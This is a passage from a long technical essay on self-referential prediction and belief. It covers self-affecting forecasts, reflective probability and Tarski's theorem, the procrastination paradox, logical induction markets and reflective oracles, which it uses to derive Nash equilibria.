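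The jumps may be too small to matter. Suppose each of a million voters switches sides when the forecast passes a threshold, and no two voters share a threshold. Then the vote share never jumps by more than one millionth, so some forecast comes within one millionth of the result it causes.

The approximation breaks down if many voters switch together. Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote when the forecast is below 50% and 40% otherwise, because complacent supporters stay at home once the candidate is level or ahead. Every forecast then misses the result by at least ten percentage points. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) cites a review of research on polls and early election broadcasts that found no evidence of a large net effect on results, but some evidence of several small effects. If the total effect is small, some forecast must be nearly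 right, even if voters' reaction is discontinuous.

The objection is weaker for a belief about probabilities. A voter either votes or doesn't, but the probability of voting can change smoothly with the forecast. The objection is as strong as before if the outcome is a deterministic function of the belief, as it is for the self-referential statement in *FixDT* and would be for a program that compares the reasoner's probabilities with a threshold.

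The theorem establishes only that a correct forecast exists if its conditions hold. Rochberg quotes the conclusion of Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 paper on prices. It describes boundedness and continuity as sufficient but not necessary, and adds that both are "normally fulfilled" in the world. The claim that they are normally fulfilled is empirical, and others have disputed it. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, report that the theorem has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics. They also cite Henshel's *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (1995) for the view that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic and that the theorem therefore rarely applies.

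Economic theory gives another reason for doubt. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, remained more optimistic and maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions tend to defeat themselves.

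### Finding and judging a fixed point

For a single probability, the proof suggests a way to find a fixed point. In the earlier example of supporters who stay at home, where f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)², a forecast of 0.5 would lead to a true probability of 0.8, so the forecast is too low. A forecast of 0.75 would lead to 0.725, so it is too high, and there must be a fixed point in between. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains a fixed point soon gives about 0.73. But each test uses the value of f at a forecast that nobody has published, so the forecaster must already know f.

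Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out how much Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Suppose the farmers would expect a price of 4 without a forecast, but with one they expect a price halfway between 4 and the published figure. The self-consistent forecast is then about 5.29, compared with 5 when they believe the forecaster completely. A forecaster who misjudges their trust will publish the wrong figure. Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct public prediction may exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

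When there are many outcomes, a search over small triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, can find a belief that f barely changes. That belief may still be far from any fixed point. For example, if p is the probability of an event and f(p) = 0.999p, then f changes p = 1 by only 0.001, but the only fixed point is p = 0.

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems also don't determine how many fixed points there are. If a bank fails with probability p² when its depositors believe it will fail with probability p, then 0 and 1 are both self-consistent beliefs. If the bank instead fails with exactly the probability its depositors believe, every belief is self-consistent.

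A fixed point is not necessarily a good belief to hold. When depositors are certain that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, so their belief is correct but harmful. Palacio-Vera's model includes people called "trackers", who do whatever they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and everyone believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one is not. The forecaster could then be right every time while knowing nothing about the society except that people believe forecasts.

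## Can a reasoner hold probabilities about its own probabilities?

Unlike an ordinary forecaster, an embedded reasoner can't leave its own beliefs out of its predictions, because they are facts about the world. Let π be the sentence "My probability for π is below ½." This is the self-referential statement from *FixDT*. Its reaction function drops from 1 to 0 at ½, so no probability for π is correct. A reasoner that understands π and knows its own probabilities exactly will contradict itself whatever probability it gives π, which is a more serious problem than being wrong about one odd sentence.

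### Why exact self-knowledge fails

The contradiction needs two assumptions. The first is coherence, meaning that the reasoner's probabilities obey the usual laws, so logically equivalent sentences have the same probability and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The second is introspection, meaning that the reasoner knows with certainty whether its probability for any given sentence is below ½.

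Suppose the reasoner's probability for π is below ½, say 0.3. By introspection, the reasoner is certain that this probability is below ½. That is what π states, so by coherence its probability for π must be 1, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose the probability is ½ or more, say 0.7. The reasoner is then certain that the probability is not below ½, and so certain that π is false. Its probability for π must therefore be 0, which is again a contradiction.

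One response is to ban sentences like π. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) describes two kinds of formal language that exclude them. The first is a hierarchy, in which each language can mention only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. In the second, "the probability is at least 0.9 that" attaches to a finished sentence to make a longer one, as "not" does, so no sentence can refer to itself. But neither language can easily express the thought that Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something, because this thought generalises over all sentences. A language that treats probability as a property of sentences can express it. If that language also includes basic arithmetic, a standard result called the diagonal lemma guarantees that it contains π.

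Self-reference can also arise by accident. In one of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate called Smith says that he doesn't have much confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith turns out to be the next prime minister, his remark is about itself.

Weakening introspection does not remove the problem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers only the principle that anyone certain of a sentence is also certain of being certain of it. Let λ be the sentence "The reasoner is not certain of λ." If the reasoner were certain of λ, it would be certain of being certain of λ, and therefore certain that λ is false. A coherent reasoner cannot be certain of both a sentence and its negation, so the reasoner is not certain of λ. That is what λ states, so this argument proves λ. But a reasoner that is certain of everything provable must then be certain of λ, which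 is a contradiction.

The argument works only if the principle is an axiom, because otherwise it does not prove λ. As the paper notes, the principle might still be true of some reasoner without being one of the axioms.

### Caie's argument for incoherence

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie, whose work Campbell-Moore summarises, used this conflict to argue against coherence. If rational agents know their own minds, and no coherent agent can do so completely, then perhaps rational agents need not be coherent. Caie also argued that the standard arguments for coherence fail for sentences like π.

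One standard argument for coherence is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whichever sentences are true. This comparison assumes that the truth is the same for both sets, but a reasoner's probability for π determines whether π is true. Caie therefore compares how accurate each set would be if the reasoner held it. The table measures inaccuracy by squared error, counting a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0.

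| Probability for π | Probability for "not π" | Is π true? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest error of any pair of probabilities, although its probabilities add up to 1.5. An agent with these beliefs can also know its own probabilities. It is certain that its probability for π is at least ½, so it gives "not π" a probability of 1.

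The other main argument is that an incoherent agent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who understands π can beat a coherent agent too. If the agent's probability is 0.4, π is true, and the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for 40 cents that is worth a dollar. If it is 0.6, π is false, and the bookmaker sells the agent a worthless ticket for 60 cents.

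Campbell-Moore's doctoral dissertation, *Self-referential probability* (2016), answers both arguments. She replies to the Dutch book argument that an agent should not bet according to its probabilities in a case like this. That seems right, because the bets show only that someone else can exploit how π works. On accuracy, she suggests that agents should judge other probabilities from the standpoint of the ones they already have. An agent that starts with ½ for both π and its negation expects an error of 0.5 from keeping those numbers and 0.75 from switching to the last row of the table, so by this standard coherence is the better choice. But an agent that judges this way ignores that holding ½ makes π false, which an embedded reasoner has good reason to take into account.

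Campbell-Moore's earlier paper has a different solution, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Kripke's method settles sentences in stages, starting with those that don't mention truth, until a further stage changes nothing. It never settles the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true"). Campbell-Moore extends the method to probabilities, and at the resulting fixed point some sentences have only a range of probabilities. She then restates introspection to say that if it is *true* that an agent's probability for a sentence is at least some number, the agent is certain that its probability is at least that number. The method never settles whether the probability of π is at least ½, so the restated principle does not apply and no contradiction follows. However, the agent has no single probability for π to act on.

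### Knowing one's probabilities to within any margin

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept both coherence and single probabilities in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), and weakened introspection very slightly. They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because the liar sentence would then produce a contradiction. MIRI, the research institute that hosted the work, described the paper's result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Such a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner gives to its sentences.

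Their reflection principle is:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1,

for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b. Outside the quotation marks, P is the reasoner's actual probability function. Inside them, P is a symbol in the reasoner's language. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.699 and 0.701, and so on. The principle doesn't require it to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

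*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that we cannot replace "if … then" with "if and only if", because a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is below 1" would then have probability below 1 exactly when it had probability 1.

Under the weaker principle, the probability of π must be ½. If it were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that this probability was between 0.35 and 0.45, and so certain of π. If it were 0.6, the reasoner would be certain that π was false. Either certainty would contradict the assumed probability. At exactly ½, the reasoner is certain that the probability lies in every interval around ½, but none of these intervals determines whether it is below ½. The reasoner can therefore give "my probability for π is below ½" a probability of ½, as coherence requires. The same argument gives probability p to a sentence equivalent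 to "my probability for this sentence is below p".

The answer is consistent but incorrect, since a probability of ½ makes π false. The reasoner cannot find this out by introspection because it would have to distinguish ½ from numbers arbitrarily close to it.

### How Kakutani's theorem gives such a reasoner

To prove that a reasoner of this kind exists, we take the set of all coherent probability distributions over the sentences of the language that are certain of chosen axioms, such as those of set theory. For each distribution Q, let F(Q) contain every distribution that describes Q correctly to within any margin, meaning that it is certain that a < P(φ) < b whenever a < Q(φ) < b. If Q belongs to F(Q), then Q describes itself correctly and satisfies the reflection principle.

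The conditions of Kakutani's theorem, in the version for infinitely many dimensions, hold for these reasons:

- The set of coherent distributions is nonempty, convex and compact. Each law of coherence concerns only a few probabilities at a time, so it survives in the limit.
- F(Q) is nonempty, because we can let the symbol P stand for Q itself and take a distribution that is certain of everything true under that reading.
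- F(Q) is convex, because a mixture of two distributions that are both certain of a statement is also certain of it.
- The graph of F is closed. Suppose Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and R₁, R₂, … approach R, with each Rₙ in F(Qₙ). If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is Qₙ(φ) for all large n. Those Rₙ are certain that P(φ) is between a and b, and therefore so is R.

The last step depends on the strict inequalities. If the principle used closed intervals, Qₙ(φ) could approach a from below without ever reaching it. The Rₙ would then not have to assign probability 1 to P(φ) being at least a, even though Q(φ) equaled a.

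For π alone, F is the repaired jump from the previous section, whose only fixed point is ½.

The theorem allows more than one solution. For the opposite sentence, "My probability for this sentence is above ½," probabilities of 0, ½ and 1 all satisfy the principle. A probability of 1 makes the reasoner certain that the sentence is true, and a probability of 0 makes it certain that the sentence is false. A probability of ½ works because the reasoner then can't tell which side of ½ its probability is on.

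### What the reasoner cannot learn about itself

A reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle can't be certain that it does. The *Walkthrough* reports that a contradiction follows if the reasoner gives probability 1 to the general statement of the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that such a reasoner must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated inside its own language. The researchers had hoped that a reasoner could start with a small probability for this claim and raise it by updating on evidence. That plan fails because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

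Benja Fallenstein proposed a still weaker principle that avoids this result. It requires the reasoner's estimates of its own probabilities to be right only on average. A reasoner with probability ½ for π could then be half sure that this probability is 0.4 and half sure that it is 0.6. The average is ½, and the reasoner gives probability ½ to the probability of π being below ½, as π requires. Applying Kakutani's theorem again shows that a reasoner can satisfy this kind of principle and be certain that it does. But the reasoner's opinions about its own probabilities can be far from the truth in either direction, as long as the errors cancel out.

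The existence proof also doesn't show how to compute the probabilities. No program can compute coherent probabilities for a theory that includes arithmetic. If one could, it would refine its estimate for each sentence until it ruled out either 0 or 1. It could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* comes as close as this allows. It describes a distribution, found with Sam Eisenstat, that a machine with a halting oracle can compute and that satisfies the reflection principle for its own definition. The main obstacle is that the axioms might prove something about the distribution that conflicts with the probabilities it should have. To prevent this, the definition begins with a search for any proof that the distribution cannot have some finite pattern of probabilities. If the search finds one,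 the definition gives the distribution the pattern that the proof rules out, so consistent axioms cannot prove anything specific about the distribution.

This trick also makes the distribution less useful, because the reasoner's axioms can specify almost nothing about its own probabilities. There are many fixed points, so the definition must choose one. A first version chooses the "least" one, which gives the first sentence on a list the lowest possible probability, then does the same for the second, and so on. A different list could lead to a different choice.

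### The procrastination paradox

Self-trust can be harmful even if it is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

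1. If it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have an argument that the button will be pressed later anyway.
2. It trusts its own future arguments.
3. So the button will be pressed in either case, and it is fine to do nothing now.

The agent does nothing. At the next step its situation is the same, so it does nothing again, and nobody ever presses the button. The argument depends only on the agent's trust in its later reasoning, not on how the agent works.

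Fallenstein and Soares mainly discuss agents that act on formal proofs. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that everything provable in set theory is true, so it can't take the second step, and it presses the button. But for the same reason it can't justify obviously safe changes to its own program if the new version would also rely on set theory. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system of Christiano and colleagues, which was meant to avoid this limitation by using probabilities, runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

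Campbell-Moore identifies a related defect in that system. The reasoner is certain that some number has a particular property, but for every n it gives probability zero to the claim that one of the first n numbers has it. A reasoner with beliefs of this kind about the button would be certain that someone will eventually press it but also certain, for any given date, that nobody will press it by then. No finite period of waiting would count against its belief that someone will eventually press the button.

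The Gaifman condition rules out such beliefs. It requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Because the condition involves infinitely many probabilities at once, every probability assignment in a sequence can satisfy it while the sequence's limit does not, so the proof from Kakutani's theorem cannot simply add it as a requirement.

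*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that a prior satisfying the condition must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. A formula of arithmetic that defined such a prior would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Eisenstat's distribution is limit-computable and therefore definable in arithmetic, so it must violate the condition somewhere. Campbell-Moore's Kripkean approach can satisfy a suitable version of the condition, but it gives some sentences only a range of probabilities.

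Changing what the agent values may be easier than changing its beliefs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces the problem for reflective oracles, the counterpart of these distributions for programs. It mentions Fallenstein's suggestion that actions far enough in the future should make little difference to the agent's utility. If each step of delay reduces the value of pressing the button by a tenth, a press after fifty steps is worth about 0.5% as much as a press now. A very late press is then almost as bad as none, so the agent can't treat pressing the button eventually as good enough.

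One commenter on that post said the concern was that a human sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now, so a formal model without this inference has not captured how people reason. Another still found the paradox hard to take seriously, because so many ways of reasoning go wrong in infinite situations and such situations seem unlikely. That is a fair point about practice, but an agent with no deadline is a natural test for a prior meant to cover an unlimited future.

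### A market in sentences

Logical induction keeps the idea of a fixed point but uses a computable process. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A separate process proves more and more theorems, which gradually determine what the shares are worth.

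The traders are programs that submit orders every day, and the time each takes to compute them can grow only polynomially with the number of days so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible profits grow without bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

The definition requires something weaker than coherence. No program can compute coherent probabilities for all sentences, and *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* points out that any computable approximation is therefore incoherent and open to some Dutch book. A logical inductor is incoherent on any given day, but it corrects any pattern of mistakes that a fast program could exploit forever.

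*Logical Induction* (2016) shows how to build a logical inductor from three parts. Budgeter stops a trader from risking more than a fixed amount. TradingFirm combines the orders of the infinite sequence of all traders into those of a single trader, which makes unlimited profits if any of them does. Only finitely many traders and sentences matter on each day, so a program can compute the combined orders. MarketMaker takes these orders as input and sets prices at which they earn almost nothing.

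MarketMaker's task seems circular. The orders depend on the day's prices, and the prices have to anticipate the orders. Brouwer's theorem shows that suitable prices exist. Consider the map that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares ordered at that price (a negative number for sales) and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Orders must vary continuously with prices, so the map is continuous and has a fixed point. There, each sentence falls into one of three cases:

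- The trader orders no shares, and so earns nothing.
- The trader buys at a price of 1, and so pays a dollar for a share that is worth at most a dollar.
- The trader sells at a price of 0, and so gives away a share that may be worth something.

The trader can't profit in any of these cases. A program can't always find the exact fixed point, so MarketMaker searches through rational prices until it finds some that limit the firm's gain on day n to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The firm's total gain is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

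### A trader who exploits the paradox

Since the market is a program, its prices are facts of arithmetic, and it must price sentences about them. For each day n, let πₙ be the sentence "On day n, the price of πₙ is below ½." One trader watches these sentences and orders 10 × (½ − x) shares when the price is x. It buys below ½ and sells above ½:

| Price of πₙ | Order | Is πₙ true? | Trader's profit |
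|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Buys 1 share | Yes | $0.60 |
| 0.45 | Buys half a share | Yes | $0.275 |
| 0.50 | None | No | $0 |
| 0.60 | Sells 1 share | No | $0.60 |

This trader wins every bet it makes, so it would earn unlimited profits if the price stayed a noticeable distance from ½ on infinitely many days. When this is the only trader, MarketMaker sets the price at the fixed point, ½.

A trader that could switch suddenly, buying one share at any price below ½ and selling one at any price from ½ up, would profit at every price. Even at exactly ½, it would sell a share in a false sentence for 50 cents. Continuity prevents this sudden switch. A trader whose order changes continuously from buying to selling must order nothing at some price in between, and it can't react fully to the difference between ½ and a number extremely close to it. The open intervals of the reflection principle similarly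 limit the reasoner's knowledge of itself, but continuity instead limits the traders who correct the reasoner, and the precision can improve from day to day.

### What holds in the long run

*Logical Induction* proves that the price of πₙ converges to ½ as n grows, and more generally that the price of a sentence equivalent to "this sentence's price today is below p" converges to p. The market also becomes nearly certain that today's price of πₙ is very close to ½. But its price for the sentence "the price of πₙ is below ½" is also close to ½.

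For ordinary sentences, the market comes to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current prices. Suppose a fast program chooses one sentence for each day, and consider the statement that the market's price for that day's sentence lies in a given interval. If the price is inside the interval by more than a margin that shrinks to zero over time, the market gives this statement a probability near 1. If the price is outside by more than the margin, the market gives it a probability near 0. This is approximate introspection by a computable reasoner, which the 2013 system could not provide.

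Other theorems concern trust in later prices. In the long run, today's price for a sentence is close to the expected value, by the market's current probabilities, of its price on a chosen later day. If the expected price were higher, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. Similarly, conditional on the market's later price for a conjecture being above 0.9, its present probability for the conjecture is about 0.9 or more. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one at 0.9, because a sentence like π could make the sharp version fail.

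The problem with the Gaifman condition remains despite these results. Each sentence's price converges, and the limits form a coherent distribution. That distribution is limit-computable, so by the argument from Tarski's theorem it must violate the condition for some property of numbers.

The greater weakness is that the guarantees hold only in the long run. If we replace only the first million days' prices with arbitrary numbers, the market still satisfies the definition, because traders can't make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. The theorems therefore give no date by which the prices become reliable. The construction is also far too slow to use, partly because MarketMaker finds its prices by trying one possibility after another.

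A logical inductor is a questionable account of what a prior should be, because its early prices depend on how we list the traders and how much money we give each of them. For sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, even the limiting prices depend on these choices.

There can be several fixed points, and the choice among them is also arbitrary. Suppose the day's sentence is "The price of this sentence today is above ½", and a trader orders 10 × (x − ½) shares when the price is x. At a price of 1, it buys five shares for a dollar each, which is exactly what they are worth. At 0, it sells five worthless shares for nothing, and at ½ it doesn't trade. MarketMaker can set any of these three prices without letting the trader profit, and it sets whichever one its search finds first.

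## What is a reflective oracle, and why does one exist?

A logical inductor is computable, but its beliefs become reliable only in the long run. A reflective oracle's answers are correct from the start, even about programs that consult the same oracle, but no program can compute the oracle itself.

### The definition

The programs in question can do two things besides ordinary computation: flip coins with any rational bias, and call the oracle. A call specifies a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. By the definition in *Reflective Oracles*, an oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such M and p:

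- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always returns 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle always returns 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or choose between them at random with any probabilities. M's calls go to the same oracle, so the oracle's answers help determine the probabilities they must be right about.

Suppose M flips a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle always returns 1 for a threshold of 0.29 and always returns 0 for 0.31, but for 0.3 it may return either value. By trying different thresholds, a program can find M's output probability to any accuracy, but it can never confirm that the probability is exactly 0.3. The reflection principle for sentences limited a reasoner's self-knowledge in the same way.

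The oracle's answers to different calls are independent, even if a program makes the same query twice. The probability that the oracle returns 1 for each M and p therefore describes it completely.

### The liar program

Let L be a program that queries the oracle about itself with threshold ½ and outputs the opposite of the answer, so L = 1 − O(L, ½). If the query returns 1 with probability x, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

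- If x is below ½, L outputs 1 with probability above ½. The oracle must then always return 1, which would make x equal to 1.
- If x is above ½, L outputs 1 with probability below ½. The oracle must then always return 0, which would make x equal to 0.
- If x is ½, L outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle may randomise.

As Leike and colleagues note, every reflective oracle must therefore answer this call with a fair coin toss. L still outputs the opposite of each answer it receives, as Contrary did. But the oracle has not made a mistake, because the call is about L's probability of outputting 1, not its output on this occasion.

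The correct odds depend on the program. If L used a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.7, so that L output 1 with probability 0.3. Another program might call the oracle about itself twice, with a threshold of ½ each time, and output 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, independently on each call, this program outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². That has to equal ½, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. If the oracle repeated its first answer on the second call, x would have to be ½ instead.

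### The existence proof

A reflective oracle has to answer correctly about infinitely many programs at once, and each program may query the oracle about any of the others. *Reflective Oracles* uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

One complication is that a program's output probability can jump when the oracle changes only slightly. Take a program that repeats some call until the answer is 1 and then outputs 1. If the call returns 1 with probability 0.001, the program is certain to output 1 eventually. If the call never returns 1, the program runs forever. The proof avoids calculating output probabilities from start to finish. It treats them as unknowns, alongside the oracle's answers, and requires only that they agree from one step of computation to the next. The two kinds of unknown are:

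- query(M, p), the probability that the oracle returns 1 to a call about M with threshold p;
- eval(M), a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1.

Here, a program includes the current contents of its tapes, so M after one step is a different program with its own value of eval.

The set-valued map starts from any pair of functions (query, eval), however inconsistent, and assigns it every pair (query′, eval′) that meets certain conditions. The conditions on eval′(M) depend on what M does next:

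| M's next step | Required value of eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Computes, and becomes N | eval(N) |
| Flips a coin, and becomes N with probability r, otherwise N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| Calls the oracle about K and p, and becomes N if the answer is 1, otherwise N′ | query(K, p) · eval(N) + (1 − query(K, p)) · eval(N′) |
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | Anything from 0 to 1 |

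The value of query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p, and 0 if eval(M) is below p. If eval(M) equals p, the value can be anything from 0 to 1.

Kakutani's theorem applies for these reasons:

- Each pair of functions is a countable list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the set of all such lists is nonempty, compact and convex.
- The map's values are nonempty and convex. For a given starting pair, each number in the new pair either has one required value or can be anything from 0 to 1, so any mixture of two permitted pairs is also permitted.
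- The graph is closed. Suppose a sequence of starting pairs approaches a limit, and so does a sequence of new pairs permitted for them. Each rule in the table involves only a few numbers, combined by adding and multiplying, so it still holds in the limit. For query′, suppose that eval(M) approaches 0.6 and p is 0.5. From some point on, eval(M) is above 0.5, so query′(M, p) is 1, and its limit is also 1. If eval(M) approaches exactly 0.5, any limit is acceptable.

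The map therefore has a fixed point. At that fixed point, the rules in the table imply that, for every n, eval(M) equals the probability that M has output 1 within n steps, plus some number between 0 and 1 times the probability that M is still running after n steps. If M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, the second term goes to 0 as n grows, so eval(M) is M's actual probability of outputting 1. The conditions on query′ then ensure that the oracle is right about M.

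The proof also works if we choose the answers to some queries in advance and require the oracle to be right only about the rest. This helps us build reflective oracles with particular properties.

### Programs that never halt

For the program that repeats a call until it returns 1, the fixed-point equation is eval(M) = x + (1 − x) · eval(M), where x is the probability that a call returns 1. If x is above 0, the only solution is 1. If x is 0, the program never halts and every value is a solution. The proof therefore covers programs that might not halt, but the oracle has to answer as if each one had some definite probability of outputting 1.

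Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. Then eval(M) can be any number q from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle returns 1 for thresholds below q and 0 for thresholds above it. If q is 0.42, the oracle has in effect assigned 0.12 of the missing 0.2 to output 1 and the other 0.08 to output 0. This assignment, called completion, turns the program's incomplete probabilities into a proper distribution.

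A program can find q by repeatedly halving an interval. If q is 0.42, the oracle returns 0 for a threshold of 0.5, 1 for 0.25, 1 for 0.375 and 0 for 0.4375, which places q between 0.375 and 0.4375. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the answer may be random if the search tries q as a threshold, but the search converges to q either way. They also show how a program can output 1 with probability exactly q. It generates a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit, narrows down q at the same time, and outputs 1 if the number is below q. This program halts with probability 1.

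Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that lets the oracle randomise at any threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 in this example. The search can then end at a different point each time, so they define the completed probability as the average end point.

Completed probabilities are consistent between programs. If one program flips a fair coin to decide which of two others to run, its completed probability is the average of theirs. This will matter for a prior defined by running randomly chosen programs. However, q depends on a program's code as well as its behaviour, so two programs that never output anything can have different values of q.

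This arbitrariness means that a reflective oracle can contain almost any information. Suppose a program runs forever on every input. We can choose its completed probability for each input in advance and, by the existence proof, some reflective oracle agrees with our choices. For example, we could set the probability for input n to 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and to 0 if it doesn't. An oracle that agrees with those choices would solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that any probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle.

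*Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) points out that an argument like the one about Contrary still rules out a general halting test for programs that can call the oracle. Completion avoids this problem by giving probabilities to programs that never halt, without revealing that they never halt.

### More than two outputs

With three possible outputs, a call also has to specify which one it is about. For a program that never halts, completing each output's probability separately could give all three outputs probability ½, for a total of 1.5. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require the completed probabilities to add up to 1. In their version of the existence proof, eval(M) is a probability distribution instead of a single number. The set of distributions is still compact and convex, so the rest of the proof is nearly the same.

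They also allow players to have different sets of moves. The oracle completes each player's probabilities over that player's own moves, and any other output counts as a failure to halt.

Fallenstein's version is for programs that write bits one at a time, perhaps forever. A call to the oracle is a query about how likely the output is to begin with a given string. If a program writes 01 and then nothing more, the oracle supplies a probability distribution over the ways the sequence could continue. Fallenstein reports that an oracle for single bits can do the same, but only through a construction that needs three tricks.

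### Choosing with one call

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose the better of two actions without simulating anything. *Reflective Oracles* gives the example of a world program that pays the agent $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. Let the utility of $20 be 1 and the utility of $15 be 0.75. Now define a program E that works out the utility of each action and then outputs 1 with probability

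(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

Here the probability is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent decides only by calling O(E, ½) and performs the action the oracle returns. Since 0.375 is below ½, the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20.

If the results of the actions are uncertain, E runs the world program once for each action and uses the sampled utilities. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is then above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The oracle answers this one query correctly if and only if the agent maximises expected utility. If the actions are equally good, the agent may randomise. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best so far with each remaining action in turn.

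The world program can incorporate the agent's prior by first drawing a hypothesis at random from it and then running that hypothesis. The hypotheses can include other agents that make the same kind of call. Simulating such an agent could lead to the same regress as in Even and Odd, but here each agent makes only one call and then halts.

The agent follows causal decision theory, so it judges an action by what the action would cause. E replaces the agent's output with 0 or 1 and leaves the rest of the world program unchanged.

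### Players who share an oracle

Suppose Even and Odd play Matching Pennies using this procedure, where 1 means heads and 0 means tails. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. If Odd plays heads with probability b, Even wins with probability b by playing heads and 1 − b by playing tails. Even's version of E therefore outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2, which equals b. By the same calculation, if Even plays heads with probability a, Odd's version of E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

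The oracle must make Even play heads if b is above ½ and tails if b is below ½. It must make Odd play heads if a is below ½ and tails if a is above ½. If b were above ½, Even would always play heads, so Odd would always play tails and b would be 0. If b were below ½, Even would always play tails, so Odd would always play heads and b would be 1. So b must be ½. Then a must also be ½, because any other value would make Odd always play the same side. These probabilities are the Nash equilibrium of the game. Both players get their randomness from the oracle, since neither has a source of its own.

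*Reflective Oracles* proves this for any number of players with two actions each. The players' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. Every Nash equilibrium can arise this way, because we can fix the oracle's answers to those queries to match the equilibrium and then extend them to a full reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the theorem itself gives no reason to expect one over another.

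The theorem derives the Nash equilibrium from individual agents' choices. Game theory normally starts with a list of players, whereas these agents treat one another as ordinary parts of the world program. *Reflective Oracles* relates the result to an idea discussed by the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, that an action should still look best after the agent accounts for having chosen it. In Matching Pennies between perfect predictors, choosing heads fails this test because it is evidence that the opponent will exploit that choice, while tossing a fair coin passes. The derivation does require all the agents to use the same oracle, which already contains a consistent set of answers about them.

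### An oracle from a game

We can also derive part of a reflective oracle from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose we have a finite list of queries, and each query's program makes at most B calls, all to queries on the list. *Reflective Oracles* constructs a game whose equilibria give correct answers to these queries. The proof needs only Nash's theorem, not a fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces.

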